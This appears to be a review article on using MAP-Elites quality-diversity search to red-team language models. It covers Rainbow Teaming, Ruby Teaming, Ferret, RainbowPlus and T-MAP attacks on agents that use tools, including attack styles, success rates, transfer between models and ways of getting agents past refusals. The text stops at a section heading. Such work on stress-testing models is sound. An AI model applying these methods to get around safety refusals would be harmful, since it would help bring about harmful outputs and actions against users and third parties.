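# Quality-diversity search with MAP-Elites for red-teaming language models

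## Red-teaming as a search problem, and how MAP-Elites works

MAP-Elites is an evolutionary search algorithm that sorts solutions into the cells of a grid, whose axes describe kinds of solution, and keeps only the best one in each cell. Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, with experiments on small neural networks and soft robots. It is a form of quality-diversity search, which looks for a collection of solutions that are each good and different from one another. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) later applied it to prompts for language models in *Rainbow Teaming*, where the solutions are attacks and the grid fills up with different inputs that make a model misbehave.

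Red-teaming is the deliberate search for such inputs. The term goes back to United States military simulations of the 1960s, in which planners tried to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). In AI, it covers almost any method of attacking a system to learn how it fails. *STAR* (2024) adopts such a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and adds that testers should come away with an overall picture of the system's risks and specific ways to trigger particular failures.

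### Attacks as a search problem

If we treat red-teaming as a search, the search space is the set of all prompts, meaning every text that somebody could send to the model. This set is too large to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads), there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of only twenty tokens. The model under test, or target model, turns a prompt into a response, and a judge scores how harmful or wrong the response is. The judge may be another language model, a classifier (a model that sorts texts under fixed labels) or a plain rule, such as code that looks for a social security number in the response.

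The search tries to raise a quality score, known by the older term "fitness" in evolutionary computation. Quality is measured from the attacker's point of view, so a high-quality prompt is one that draws a very harmful response. If the judge also has a cut-off above which a response counts as a failure, the attack success rate is the share of tested prompts whose responses score above it. This rate depends on the set of prompts as much as on the model. In the first large experiment with automated attacks, the same model failed on 4% of one set and 40% of another.

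Many methods use only the target model's responses. Without access to the model's internals, they have no gradient to follow, so they can only try a prompt, score the result and try again. Each trial requires at least one call to the target model. The number of calls a search may make is its query budget.

### How automated red-teaming began

At first, people wrote the attacks by hand. Anthropic released 38,961 of them with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The paper also reported that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types of model showed no such trend.

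Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that handwritten attacks are expensive, which limits their number and variety. They cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared Tay for many kinds of abuse but had missed this one. They proposed having a language model write the test questions. A second model, the target, answers them, and a classifier picks out the answers that count as failures. In their main experiment, the target was a chatbot version of Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters, and the classifier was a much smaller Gopher fine-tuned to recognise offensive replies.

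In the simplest version, the attacking model generated half a million questions without any training for the task. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a reward that grew with the judge's confidence that the reply was offensive. Because such training tends to collapse onto a single rewarding output, they added a penalty for drifting too far from the attacker's original way of writing. With the weakest penalty they tried, the attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because it had converged on slight variations of one hypothetical question.

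A somewhat stronger penalty produced questions about as varied and effective as those written by paid human adversaries, so the collapse depended on the penalty's strength. But Perez and colleagues measured variety of wording, using self-BLEU, which counts the overlap of words within a set of texts (lower values mean more varied wording). Two questions can share almost no words and still exploit the same weakness, and the method did not specify which kinds of attack the set should contain.

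Repetition became a worry because a run that returns ten thousand versions of one trick has found only one weakness, however high its attack success rate. A developer who trains the model against those prompts may have repaired only that weakness. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the concern that a search guided by a single harmfulness score can keep selecting one effective family of attacks. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, make a similar point about attacks on models that grade reasoning steps. Both papers state the problem as motivation and do not measure it, so the 78% figure remains the stronger evidence, even though it comes from one chatbot and one training method.

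### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

Researchers in evolutionary computation had studied a similar problem years earlier. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes randomly changed copies of the better ones (mutation), scores the copies, and repeats. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that the score can lead such a search into a dead end. A problem is deceptive, in their usage, when following the score is unlikely to lead to the goal in reasonable time. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart looks like the direct way out but fails. Escaping requires first pushing them together, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley call the intermediate solutions on the way to a good one stepping stones, and a score that measures closeness to the goal may give them no credit.

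Their remedy, novelty search, drops the goal from the scoring altogether and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from what came before. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance, in behaviour, from its k nearest neighbours among the current population and a store of earlier novel candidates:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over the k nearest neighbours μᵢ

They tested this on a simulated robot steered through a maze by a small neural network. The conventional search rewarded networks for ending close to the exit, while novelty search rewarded them for ending somewhere new. In the harder of two mazes, where dead ends run close to the exit, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for the conventional search and 4 for a search with random selection.

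When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, so that a robot could wander off into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, hardly better than the 2 of 100 for conventional search. There were now endless ways to end up somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. The space of prompts looks more like the open maze, since a prompt can be new and harmless in any number of ways. A search that rewarded only novelty would probably use most of its queries on new but harmless prompts.

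Another of their variations resembles the later MAP-Elites algorithm. They laid a square grid over the maze and treated all robots that ended in the same square as identical. This made little difference to novelty search except on the coarsest grids, of four and sixteen squares. With sixteen squares, it still solved the maze, but took about 117,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 35,000 without a grid. A rough record of the kinds of behaviour the search had already produced was enough for finding stepping stones.

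Pure novelty search has no measure of how good a solution is. Adding a single performance score for all candidates restores the old difficulty, because different kinds of solution then compete with each other. Lehman and Stanley, as Mouret and Clune retell it, compare this to racing butterflies, bacteria, bears and badgers against each other, which is a poor way to find the fastest butterfly. So in a second algorithm from 2011, novelty search with local competition, they let each candidate compete on performance only with its nearest neighbours in behaviour. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) call it perhaps the first true quality-diversity algorithm (the term comes from a 2015 conference paper by Pugh's group). They describe the task these algorithms share as dividing the space of behaviours into niches that together cover it, then maximising quality within each niche.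 All niches count equally, even those where the best solution is poor.

MAP-Elites does this more simply. The user fixes the niches in advance as the cells of a grid. A new solution competes only with the one already in its cell, so the algorithm looks up one entry and computes no distances.

In one experiment, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to detect whether an object appears in both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina". They measured a network's quality as its percentage of correct answers over all 256 possible patterns. One axis of the grid was connection cost, the summed squared length of the network's connections. The other was modularity, roughly how far the network divides into separate clusters. Each axis had 512 steps, giving 262,144 cells. They compared MAP-Elites with a conventional evolutionary algorithm that selected only for correct answers, novelty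 search with local competition, and random sampling. Every method had 20 runs and the same number of evaluations. They put all the networks from the other methods into the same kind of grid, again keeping only the best one per cell.

MAP-Elites scored highest on all four of Mouret and Clune's measures (p < 10⁻⁷). It filled more cells, and its networks came closer on average to the best known for their cells, whether the average covered every cell filled by any method or only those filled in that run. It also found the best single network, which surprised them because the conventional algorithm searched only for that. They suspect that the retina problem is deceptive and that the conventional algorithm got stuck. The networks' lineages fit that explanation. Most elites (their word for the best solution in a cell) had a parent from a nearby cell, but the four complete lineages they traced crossed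 large parts of the grid, so good networks had descended from networks of a very different kind.

The paper is an early draft, and Mouret and Clune warn against drawing firm conclusions from its preliminary data. The text gives 10,000 evaluations for the retina runs, but the methods section lists 10,000 iterations in batches of 2,000, or about 20 million evaluations. The larger figure must be closer if the runs filled much of the grid. The advantage of MAP-Elites was also less complete with simulated soft robots. Over five to eight finished runs per method, it again filled far more cells than two conventional controls, but its fastest robot was not significantly faster than theirs, and the robots in its filled cells were further below the best known for those cells. Mouret and Clune attribute this to the controls having used all their evaluations on very few cells. On this evidence, using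 evaluations to find variety does not always produce a better best solution.

### The algorithm step by step

Stated generally, the problem needs two functions. The quality score f(x) gives every solution x a number. The behaviour descriptor d(x) gives it a position on the axes that the user has chosen. Cutting each axis into intervals, or into named categories, produces the cells, and the grid as a whole is the archive. For every cell c the algorithm looks for its elite:

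x*(c) = the x with the highest f(x) among all x for which d(x) falls in c

A single-objective optimiser searches the whole space for the x with the highest score, with no separate requirement of variety. MAP-Elites with a nine-cell archive searches for the best x in each cell. In practice, the algorithm can only keep the best x it has found so far, and a better one may exist.

One cannot solve the nine problems by going to each cell and reading off its contents, because nobody knows beforehand which solutions belong where. One has to produce a solution and see where it lands. For prompts the loop runs like this:

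1. Seed the archive. Write or load a first batch of prompts, score them and put each in its cell. Where several land in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Select a parent. Pick one of the filled cells at random, each with the same probability, and take its elite.
3. Mutate it. For a robot this may mean adding random noise to a list of numbers. For a prompt the mutator, a language model, rewrites the parent into a new candidate x′.
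4. Evaluate the candidate. The target model responds to x′, and the judge's score for the response gives f(x′).
5. Locate its cell by computing d(x′).
6. Keep or discard. If the cell is empty, x′ moves in. If the cell has an elite, x′ replaces it only when f(x′) is higher, and otherwise the search throws x′ away.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the query budget runs out. The same steps also work for solutions that aren't attacks. For example, *DéjàQ* (2026) uses them to evolve practice problems for training a language model.

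In the default version, strong and weak elites have the same chance of becoming parents, because step 2 doesn't use the score. The archive never gets worse by its own scores, because a filled cell stays filled and its stored score never falls.

Mouret and Clune distinguish two reasons why a cell may still be empty when the search ends. There may be no solution that belongs in it (for example, no robot may have a certain combination of height and weight), or such solutions may exist but the search didn't find one. The archive looks the same in both cases.

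The drawback of MAP-Elites is the number of evaluations it needs. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018), a follow-up that Mouret co-wrote, aims to reduce that number. In red-teaming, every evaluation requires a call to the target model and usually another to a judge.

### An archive of nine cells

A made-up example is small enough to follow by hand. One axis of the archive is the risk category, that is, what kind of harm the prompt asks for: fraud, hate speech or violation of privacy. The other axis is the attack style. In role play the request comes inside a fictional part, in authority manipulation the sender claims some rank or office, and the third style uses deliberate misspellings. The judge scores responses from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as harmful as can be). After seeding, five of the nine cells have an elite:

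| | Role play | Authority manipulation | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 0.4 | empty |
| Hate speech | 0.2 | 0.7 | empty |
| Privacy violation | 0.3 | empty | empty |

In the first update, the search picks the fraud prompt with role play (score 0.9) as a parent, and the mutator rewrites it with misspellings. The target model's response scores 0.6. The cell for fraud and misspellings is empty, so the search stores the new prompt there and leaves the parent in its own cell.

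In the second update, the algorithm draws the privacy prompt with role play, one of the weakest in the archive at 0.3. The mutator keeps the role play and changes the subject to hate speech. The new prompt scores 0.8, so it replaces that cell's elite, which scored 0.2. A search that kept only its strongest attack would have dropped the privacy prompt long before and could not have used it as a stepping stone.

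In the third update, the mutator makes a version of the new hate-speech prompt (0.8) that uses authority manipulation. This candidate scores 0.5. The cell for hate speech with authority manipulation already has an elite scoring 0.7, so the search discards the candidate. Two other cells have elites with lower scores (0.4 and 0.3), but the search compares a candidate only with the elite in its own cell.

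In the fourth update, the search turns the fraud prompt with authority manipulation (score 0.4) into a request for private information in the same style. The target model mostly refuses, so the new prompt scores only 0.1. Its cell is empty, so the search keeps it, even though it discarded a prompt that scored five times as high in the previous update.

Seven cells now have an elite:

| | Role play | Authority manipulation | Misspellings |
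|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Hate speech | 0.8 | 0.7 | empty |
| Privacy violation | 0.3 | 0.1 | empty |

The prompt that scored 0.1 is worth keeping for two reasons. It can become a parent later, as the prompt that scored 0.3 did. It also records that the search has produced at least one prompt of this kind and that the target model resisted it, though one prompt is very little evidence of how the model responds to others like it.

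### Measuring the archive

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ran MAP-Elites on three language models with a grid of 625 cells and reported five measures. All five are easy to work out for the small archive.

Coverage is the share of the archive's cells that hold an elite, here 7/9 or about 78%. The scores don't affect it, so the prompt at 0.1 counts as much as the one at 0.9. Papers use different denominators. Munshi and colleagues divide by all cells, as here, whereas Mouret and Clune divided by the number of cells filled in at least one run of any method. Their approach gives a higher figure when some cells stay empty in every run.

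The peak is the highest score in the archive, 0.9. The mean is the average score of the seven filled cells, 3.8/7 or about 0.54, and excludes the two empty cells.

The QD-score, which Pugh's group introduced along with the term quality diversity, is the sum of the quality scores of all elites:

0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 3.8

The QD-score, which is the sum of the elites' scores, rises when the search fills a new cell or improves an old one, so people use it to compare whole runs. However, it doesn't separate the number of filled cells from the quality of their elites. A QD-score of 3.8 could come from four elites at 0.95 and five empty cells, or from more filled cells with weaker elites.

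A vulnerability niche is a filled cell whose elite has a harm score above a chosen threshold. Munshi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, which gives the small archive four vulnerability niches, with elites scoring 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

The measures do not move together, as the four updates show:

| | Coverage | QD-score | Mean | Peak | Niches above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After seeding | 5/9 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 2 |
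| First update (empty cell filled) | 6/9 | 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Second update (elite replaced) | 6/9 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Third update (candidate rejected) | 6/9 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Fourth update (weak candidate kept) | 7/9 | 3.8 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 4 |

The peak stayed at 0.9 while the number of vulnerability niches doubled, so tracking only the strongest attack would have shown no progress. The fourth update lowered the mean from 0.62 to 0.54 without weakening any stored attack, and it raised coverage without adding a successful one. Shihab and Afrin therefore separately report exploit coverage, the share of all cells whose elite is a successful attack. If success means a score above 0.5, exploit coverage here is 4/9, or 44%. The attack success rate of the stored prompts is 4/7, or 57%, because it excludes the empty cells. Both figures depend on the threshold, and at 0.65 only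 three attacks would count as successful.

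## Running MAP-Elites on prompts

Random noise works as a mutation for a robot or a small neural network, but swapping random words in a prompt nearly always produces nonsense, which rarely draws a harmful response. A language model makes the mutations instead, because it can change a prompt a great deal and still return fluent text. The quality score needs a judge because the harmfulness of a paragraph can't be measured as directly as a robot's walking speed in a simulator.

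The behaviour descriptor is harder to replace. In the original algorithm, d(x) is calculated from a finished solution, for example as the connection cost of a network. There is no such calculation for whether a prompt is emotional manipulation, and a classifier would sometimes be wrong. Samvelyan and colleagues avoided the need for a classifier by changing the order of the steps, and several later systems use the same order.

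### One iteration of Rainbow Teaming

Their archive for safety tests has 100 cells. One axis lists ten risk categories, including fraud, terrorism and self-harm. The other lists ten attack styles, including slang, role play and hypothetical questions. The mutator and the judge are both instruction-tuned Llama 2 models from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The search needs no seed prompts from outside, because the mutator first writes some for each risk category and then rewrites them in the attack styles. After that, every iteration goes as follows:

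1. Draw a parent from the archive. All elites have the same chance.
2. Draw a destination, which is a different cell from the parent's. Cells with low scores have a better chance.
3. Rewrite the parent once per axis. The first rewrite moves it to the destination's risk category, and the second gives it the destination's attack style. A filter then drops the candidate if its wording is still too close to the parent's.
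4. Send the candidate to the target model.
5. Compare two responses. The judge receives the response to the candidate and the stored response to the destination's elite, without the prompts, and picks the more unsafe one. It does this several times, with the two responses in both orders, and the majority decides.
6. Keep the winner in the destination cell.

Step 2 uses a score from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, which estimates the probability that a response is unsafe. Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *Ruby Teaming*, a successor to Rainbow Teaming, print the formula for the draw. If s(c) is the score of the elite in cell c, then

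P(c) = exp((1 − s(c))/T) / Σ exp((1 − s(c′))/T), summed over all cells c′

The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favours weak cells, and both teams set it to 0.1. At that setting, a cell with a score of 0.4 is about 148 times as likely to become the destination as a cell with a score of 0.9. This focuses the search where there is most to gain, as long as the weak cells can improve. If every attack failed in ten of the hundred cells, leaving them at 0 while the other ninety reached 1, those ten would receive more than 99.9% of all draws, and the search would almost stop refining the rest.

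Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for choosing each candidate's cell in advance. It removes the need for a classifier, which might put candidates in the wrong cell. It also corrects for the mutator's biases, because an unconstrained mutator might miss whole categories. And it avoids wasting iterations on parts of the archive that already contain effective attacks.

The drawback is that nothing checks whether the mutator followed its instructions. The original algorithm assigns a solution to a cell based on the solution's actual features, but here the cell depends on what the mutator was told to write. If the mutator is told to turn a fraud prompt into hate speech and returns another fraud prompt, the search still files it under hate speech.

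Llama Guard's score is used only to choose a candidate's destination cell, and the judge's comparison decides which prompt survives. A candidate can therefore replace an elite that has a higher score, so a cell's score can fall, which is impossible in default MAP-Elites. The team preferred comparisons partly because a numerical score has a maximum, and no candidate can improve on an elite that has reached it.

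Each iteration takes two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge, so 2,000 iterations take 14,000 calls. Each call handles a whole batch of prompts. The paper gives the batch size as 16 in one place and 32 in another, so a run produces 32,000 to 64,000 candidates for 100 places in the archive. A typical run took around two days on a cluster of Nvidia A100 processors.

The same loop works with different archive axes and a different test for success. For trivia questions, Samvelyan and colleagues used a three-dimensional archive whose axes were topic, question word and question length. A question counted as a successful attack when a small Llama 2 model answered it worse than a large one did. A question that failed could still enter an empty cell, with a score of 0.1, as a starting point for later mutations.

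### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

In the main experiment, the team ran the search three times against each target, with 2,000 iterations per run. GPT-4, which had no part in the search, then labelled the responses to the stored prompts as safe or unsafe. Based on these labels, about 92% of the prompts succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The success rate was also at least 90% against the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-chat, so larger models in the same family were not obviously better protected.

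These attack success rates cover only the final archive, which holds the prompts kept from tens of thousands of candidates, so they don't mean that 92% of all attempts worked. Since all 100 cells were full, the rate is also the exploit coverage. If the labels are right, the search found a working attack for about 92 of the 100 combinations of risk and style.

The targets in this experiment ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer can place before the user's message. Samvelyan and colleagues repeated the search against Llama 2-chat 7B with two such prompts. The success rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 51% with an older Meta prompt that stressed safety, and to 82% with one that stressed only helpfulness. Meta had withdrawn the safety prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The 92% therefore describes the model in its least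 protected state, and all four targets are small open models that are now outdated.

Nine of the twelve researchers listed an affiliation with Meta, which made the Llama targets. Meta researchers therefore used the method on their own company's models from the start, but a research paper is not evidence that it became part of Meta's testing before release.

### How well the attacks transfer

An archive evolved against one model might expose weaknesses that many models share, or only quirks of that model. To find out, the team sent the prompts from each target's final archives to the other models. They counted a prompt as successful if Llama Guard found any of four responses unsafe, which is a looser test than judging a single response.

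| Archive evolved against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, prompts succeeded half as often on another model as on their original target. Results varied widely between models. Vicuna's archive worked just as well on Mistral as on Vicuna itself, while Mistral's archive almost never worked on Llama 2-chat.

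Attacks generally transferred better from more robust models to less robust ones. A plausible explanation is that crude attacks are enough to beat a weak target, so the search never has to find stronger ones. Sharing a base model explains less. Vicuna and Llama 2-chat are both built on Llama 2, but only 3% of Vicuna's archive worked on Llama 2-chat, which went through Meta's safety training. The table suggests that a tester who can't afford many queries to an expensive model can evolve the archive on a robust substitute. Llama 3's archive reached 66% on GPT-4o, even though the search never queried GPT-4o.

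### Ruby Teaming adds a memory

Rainbow Teaming discards an elite once a candidate beats it, along with any hint about why the old prompt worked. Toh and colleagues keep the last three winning prompts of each cell, with a short critique of each. Another language model writes the critique after reading the prompt and the target's response, assessing how well the prompt drew out the intended kind of harm. When the search picks that cell as a destination again, the mutator receives this history for the second rewrite, which changes the attack style.

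They call the memory a third dimension of the archive, but it doesn't add new kinds of attack to look for, as an ordinary axis would. Each cell still has one current elite, and the mutator uses the older prompts only as guidance.

The Ruby Teaming experiment used an archive of 110 cells, one for each combination of eleven risk categories and ten attack styles, and ran the search against Llama 2-chat 7B for 3,000 iterations. The classifier Llama Guard 2 counted an attack as successful only if the response violated the cell's own risk category. Ruby Teaming reached a success rate of 74%, compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming. More than half of the gain came from two categories. Success rose from 0% to 70% for specialised advice (such as medical or legal) and from 30% to 90% for privacy. Neither method had any success with prompts about child sexual exploitation.

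Toh and colleagues also found that the successes were spread more evenly over the risk categories, with Shannon's evenness index rising from 0.89 to 0.95. The index is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln S, where pᵢ is category i's share of all successful prompts and S is the number of categories. It equals 1 when every category has the same number of successes. Because the index compares only the counts per category, it would be just as high for an archive that repeated one trick in all eleven categories.

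A longer memory did not help. After 1,000 iterations, success was 62% with a memory of two prompts, 65% with three and 49% with four. It is unclear why a fourth prompt would lower success so much, and part of the drop may be chance variation between runs.

Toh and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of Rainbow Teaming, and they acknowledge that this weakens the comparison. They attribute the failure mainly to their mutator, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, whereas the original mutator had 70 billion. Their classifier and risk categories also differed from the original. In this experiment, then, memory helped a weak mutator against one small target, and a stronger mutator may need it less.

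The archive was also useful for generating more prompts. GPT-4 wrote 271 new prompts as variations on the 81 successful ones, and 61% of the variations also succeeded.

### Ferret scores several candidates

In *Ferret*, later in 2024, an overlapping group from Singapore (Pala, Toh and colleagues) changed a different step. Rainbow Teaming generates one candidate for the chosen destination and compares it with the elite, whereas Ferret's mutator generates several, up to five in the paper's tests. A filter removes those that Llama Guard 2 assigns to the wrong risk category. A scoring function then ranks the rest, and only the best one is compared with the elite.

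They tried four scoring functions and favoured a reward model, a language model fine-tuned to tell which of two prompts is the more harmful. Its training data were 24,000 ranked pairs of prompts from earlier runs of the search. Against Llama 2-chat 7B, the results were:

| | Success by Llama Guard 2 | Success by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 49% | 92% |
| Rainbow Teaming with the category filter | 89% | 81% |
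| Ferret with the reward model | 95% | 95% |

The paper's headline advantage of 46 percentage points over Rainbow Teaming is the difference between 49% and 95% in the first column. The category filter alone accounts for 40 of those points, and ranking several candidates adds the other 6. Similarly, against Llama 3-Instruct 8B, the filter raised success from 60% to 92%, and the rest of Ferret raised it to 94%. In the GPT-4 column, plain Rainbow Teaming was close to Ferret, and against Llama 3 it was one point ahead.

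The two columns differ so much because GPT-4 accepted any unsafe response, whereas Llama Guard 2 accepted only responses that violated the category on the cell's label. Many of Rainbow Teaming's prompts evidently drew harmful responses in the wrong category, which is a risk of choosing a prompt's cell before writing the prompt. Pala and colleagues attribute part of the problem to their small mutator, again a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The two judges may also differ in strictness, so the gap isn't an exact count of misfiled prompts. Ferret's filter checks only the risk category, so a prompt with the wrong attack style still gets through.

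Ferret's clearer benefit was speed. It took 112 minutes to reach a 75% success rate, as judged by Llama Guard 2, while Rainbow Teaming with the filter took 202. The gap was smaller at 90%, which Ferret reached in 299 minutes and Rainbow Teaming with the filter in 352. Generating more candidates per iteration helped up to a point, and runs with three, four or five candidates all ended near 94%.

The team also reported better transfer to other models, with an average success rate of 51% for Ferret, 47% for Rainbow Teaming with the filter and 35% without it. These averages include each archive's success on the model it evolved against. Without those results, the averages fall to 43%, 39% and 31%, so Ferret is still slightly ahead of filtered Rainbow Teaming.

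*FERRET* (2026) shares its name with Ferret but describes an unrelated method for attacks that run over several turns of conversation and can include images.

### RainbowPlus keeps several prompts per cell

A 10 by 10 archive can return at most 100 prompts, however many successful ones the search has produced along the way. Samvelyan and colleagues listed this as a limitation and suggested storing several prompts in the same cell. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, did so. In their version, a candidate enters its destination cell whenever its score exceeds a threshold, and nothing has to leave:

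G[z] ← G[z] ∪ {x′ : f(x′) > η}

Here G[z] is the set of prompts in cell z, f(x′) is the probability, according to a small version of Llama Guard 3, that the response to x′ is unsafe, and η is 0.6. They dropped the pairwise judge because comparing M candidates with m stored prompts takes M × m comparisons, and m keeps growing. Scoring the candidates separately takes only M evaluations. The change removes the competition that is central to MAP-Elites, because a cell now keeps every prompt that was good enough and a better prompt no longer displaces a worse one.

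According to the abstract, RainbowPlus generates 100 times more unique prompts than Rainbow Teaming, 10,418 compared with 100 for the target Ministral-8B. Rainbow Teaming would have returned 100 prompts however long it ran, because its archive holds only 100 and it discards every prompt that is replaced. RainbowPlus generates 20 candidates in each of 1,000 iterations and keeps all that pass the threshold, so we should expect it to store thousands. A fairer comparison would count the distinct successful prompts that each search produced with the same query budget, including those that Rainbow Teaming later replaced. Samvelyan and colleagues estimated that including archive snapshots saved earlier in a run could enlarge their own collection about tenfold.

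It is also unclear whether the hundred or so prompts in an average cell, out of 10,418 in total, are distinct attacks or small variations on a few. Dang and colleagues measured variety of wording with self-BLEU, which takes too long to compute on large sets, so they applied it only to a reduced archive containing the highest-scoring prompt from each cell. That reduced archive was about as varied as Rainbow Teaming's.

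The reduced version of RainbowPlus, which keeps one prompt per cell, can be compared with Rainbow Teaming on equal numbers of prompts, and it did better. With seed prompts from one public dataset, 95.55% of its prompts succeeded against Ministral-8B, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. Against Gemma-2-9b with another dataset, the figures were 89.04% and 2.84%. The abstract puts the 95.55% next to the 10,418 prompts, but the percentage comes from the reduced version and the prompt count from the version that keeps every prompt.

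These margins have the same weakness as Ruby Teaming's, since the mutator had only 3 billion parameters and Rainbow Teaming depends heavily on its mutator. The judge that picked the best prompt in each cell and the judge that measured success were both versions of Llama Guard 3, so they may share errors. RainbowPlus was faster against two of the four targets (against Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it took 10.75 hours compared with 14.81) and slower against the other two.

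### Changes to what the archive holds

Other groups have kept the grid and changed how they fill it. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) has the mutator write from the point of view of a persona, either an expert red-teamer or an ordinary user. *RedTWIZ* (2025) adapts Ferret to multi-turn attacks, mainly ones meant to elicit malicious code. Each of its 100 cells holds a set of prompts, and mutations keep the category and style of the original, so an attack can't move between cells. When Samvelyan and colleagues restricted Rainbow Teaming to mutations within a cell, it performed worse.

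*AgenticRed* (2026) keeps an archive of whole red-teaming systems. A language model writes a new attack program after looking at the earlier ones, and the search keeps the programs with the best benchmark results. The method uses an archive and evolutionary terms, but it selects by performance and doesn't require different kinds of program, so it is closer to a single-objective optimiser than to MAP-Elites.

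*ARES* (2026) uses a Ferret-style search as a baseline and takes the 3,000 highest-scoring prompts from the final archive. Selecting by score can reduce the diversity that the grid preserves, because most of the sample may come from the cells with the strongest attacks.

### T-MAP attacks agents that use tools

Apart from the occasional rule-based judge, all the systems above look for harmful text. An agent, a language model that can operate tools such as an email account or a web browser, can also do harm through its actions. An attacker then needs the agent both to accept a harmful request and to carry it out. The agent may accept but fail because it calls a tool with the wrong parameters or lacks a permission.

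*T-MAP* (2026), from researchers at KAIST, UCLA and DeepAuto.ai, adapts the search to this problem. Its archive has eight risk categories and eight attack styles. A judge sorts each attempt into one of four levels: the agent refused, its tool calls produced errors, it completed part of the harm, or it completed all of the harm. A candidate replaces the elite if it reaches a higher level. If the levels are equal, the judge compares the records of what the agent did and keeps the prompt that came closer to the intended harm.

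These records also guide the mutations in two ways. An analyst model reads the parent's record to learn why the attack worked and the record of the destination's elite to learn why it fell short. It passes both findings to the mutator. The search also maintains a graph of tool calls. Each arrow stands for using one tool directly after another and lists how often that step has succeeded and failed, with reasons. The mutator can consult the graph to avoid sequences that tend to fail.

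T-MAP also reverses how Rainbow Teaming chooses cells. It picks parents from cells with successful attacks and picks the destination uniformly at random from the whole grid. A cell where attacks keep failing therefore can't use up most of the query budget, which was only 300 prompts per environment, or fewer than five per cell.

In the main experiment, the target was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model of 2025, connected to one of five sets of tools. The researchers compared T-MAP with several simpler methods, including an evolutionary search modelled on Rainbow Teaming that ignores the records. The table gives the share of the 64 elites that led the agent to complete the harm:

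| Tools | Rainbow-style search | T-MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 28.1% | 64.1% |
| Gmail | 10.9% | 46.9% |
| Web browser | 3.1% | 37.5% |
| File system | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Average | 32.5% | 57.8% |

The web browser results show most clearly why the records matter. About 59% of the Rainbow-style search's elites got past the agent's refusals there, but only 3% led to completed harm. T-MAP lowered the refusal rate from about 41% to 22%, and a far larger share of its unrefused attacks led to completed harm. It also found more ways of doing harm, averaging 21.8 different successful sequences of tool calls per environment, compared with 12.8.

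Removing the graph lowered completed attacks from 58.4% to 45.7% and raised tool errors from 11% to 20%. Removing the analyst model lowered completed attacks to 49.8% and raised refusals from 12% to 16%. The graph seems mainly to help attacks run to the end, and the analyst seems mainly to help them get past refusals.

T-MAP also did better than the Rainbow-style search against each of nine target models in the code environment. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still refused relatively often, while Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5 were easier to attack. When the agent had tools from several services at once, most methods completed a smaller share of attacks, but T-MAP still completed the largest share. About 46% of the distinct tool sequences it found crossed from one service to another, compared with 14% to 23% for the other methods.

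DeepSeek-V3.2 was both the mutator and the judge, so it could have favoured its own attacks. However, the levels it assigned to a sample of 96 attempts correlated at 0.83 with those assigned by human annotators. It is less certain how many of the attacks would work in real deployments, which usually add permission checks and ask the user to confirm risky actions. These safeguards may stop attacks that succeeded in the experiments' sandboxes.

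## Searching for one strong attack and searching for many different ones

The best-known automated attacks on language models search for whatever does best on one harmful request or one score, without keeping an archive. Comparing them with MAP-Elites shows the benefits and drawbacks of its grid.

### What single-objective optimisers maximise

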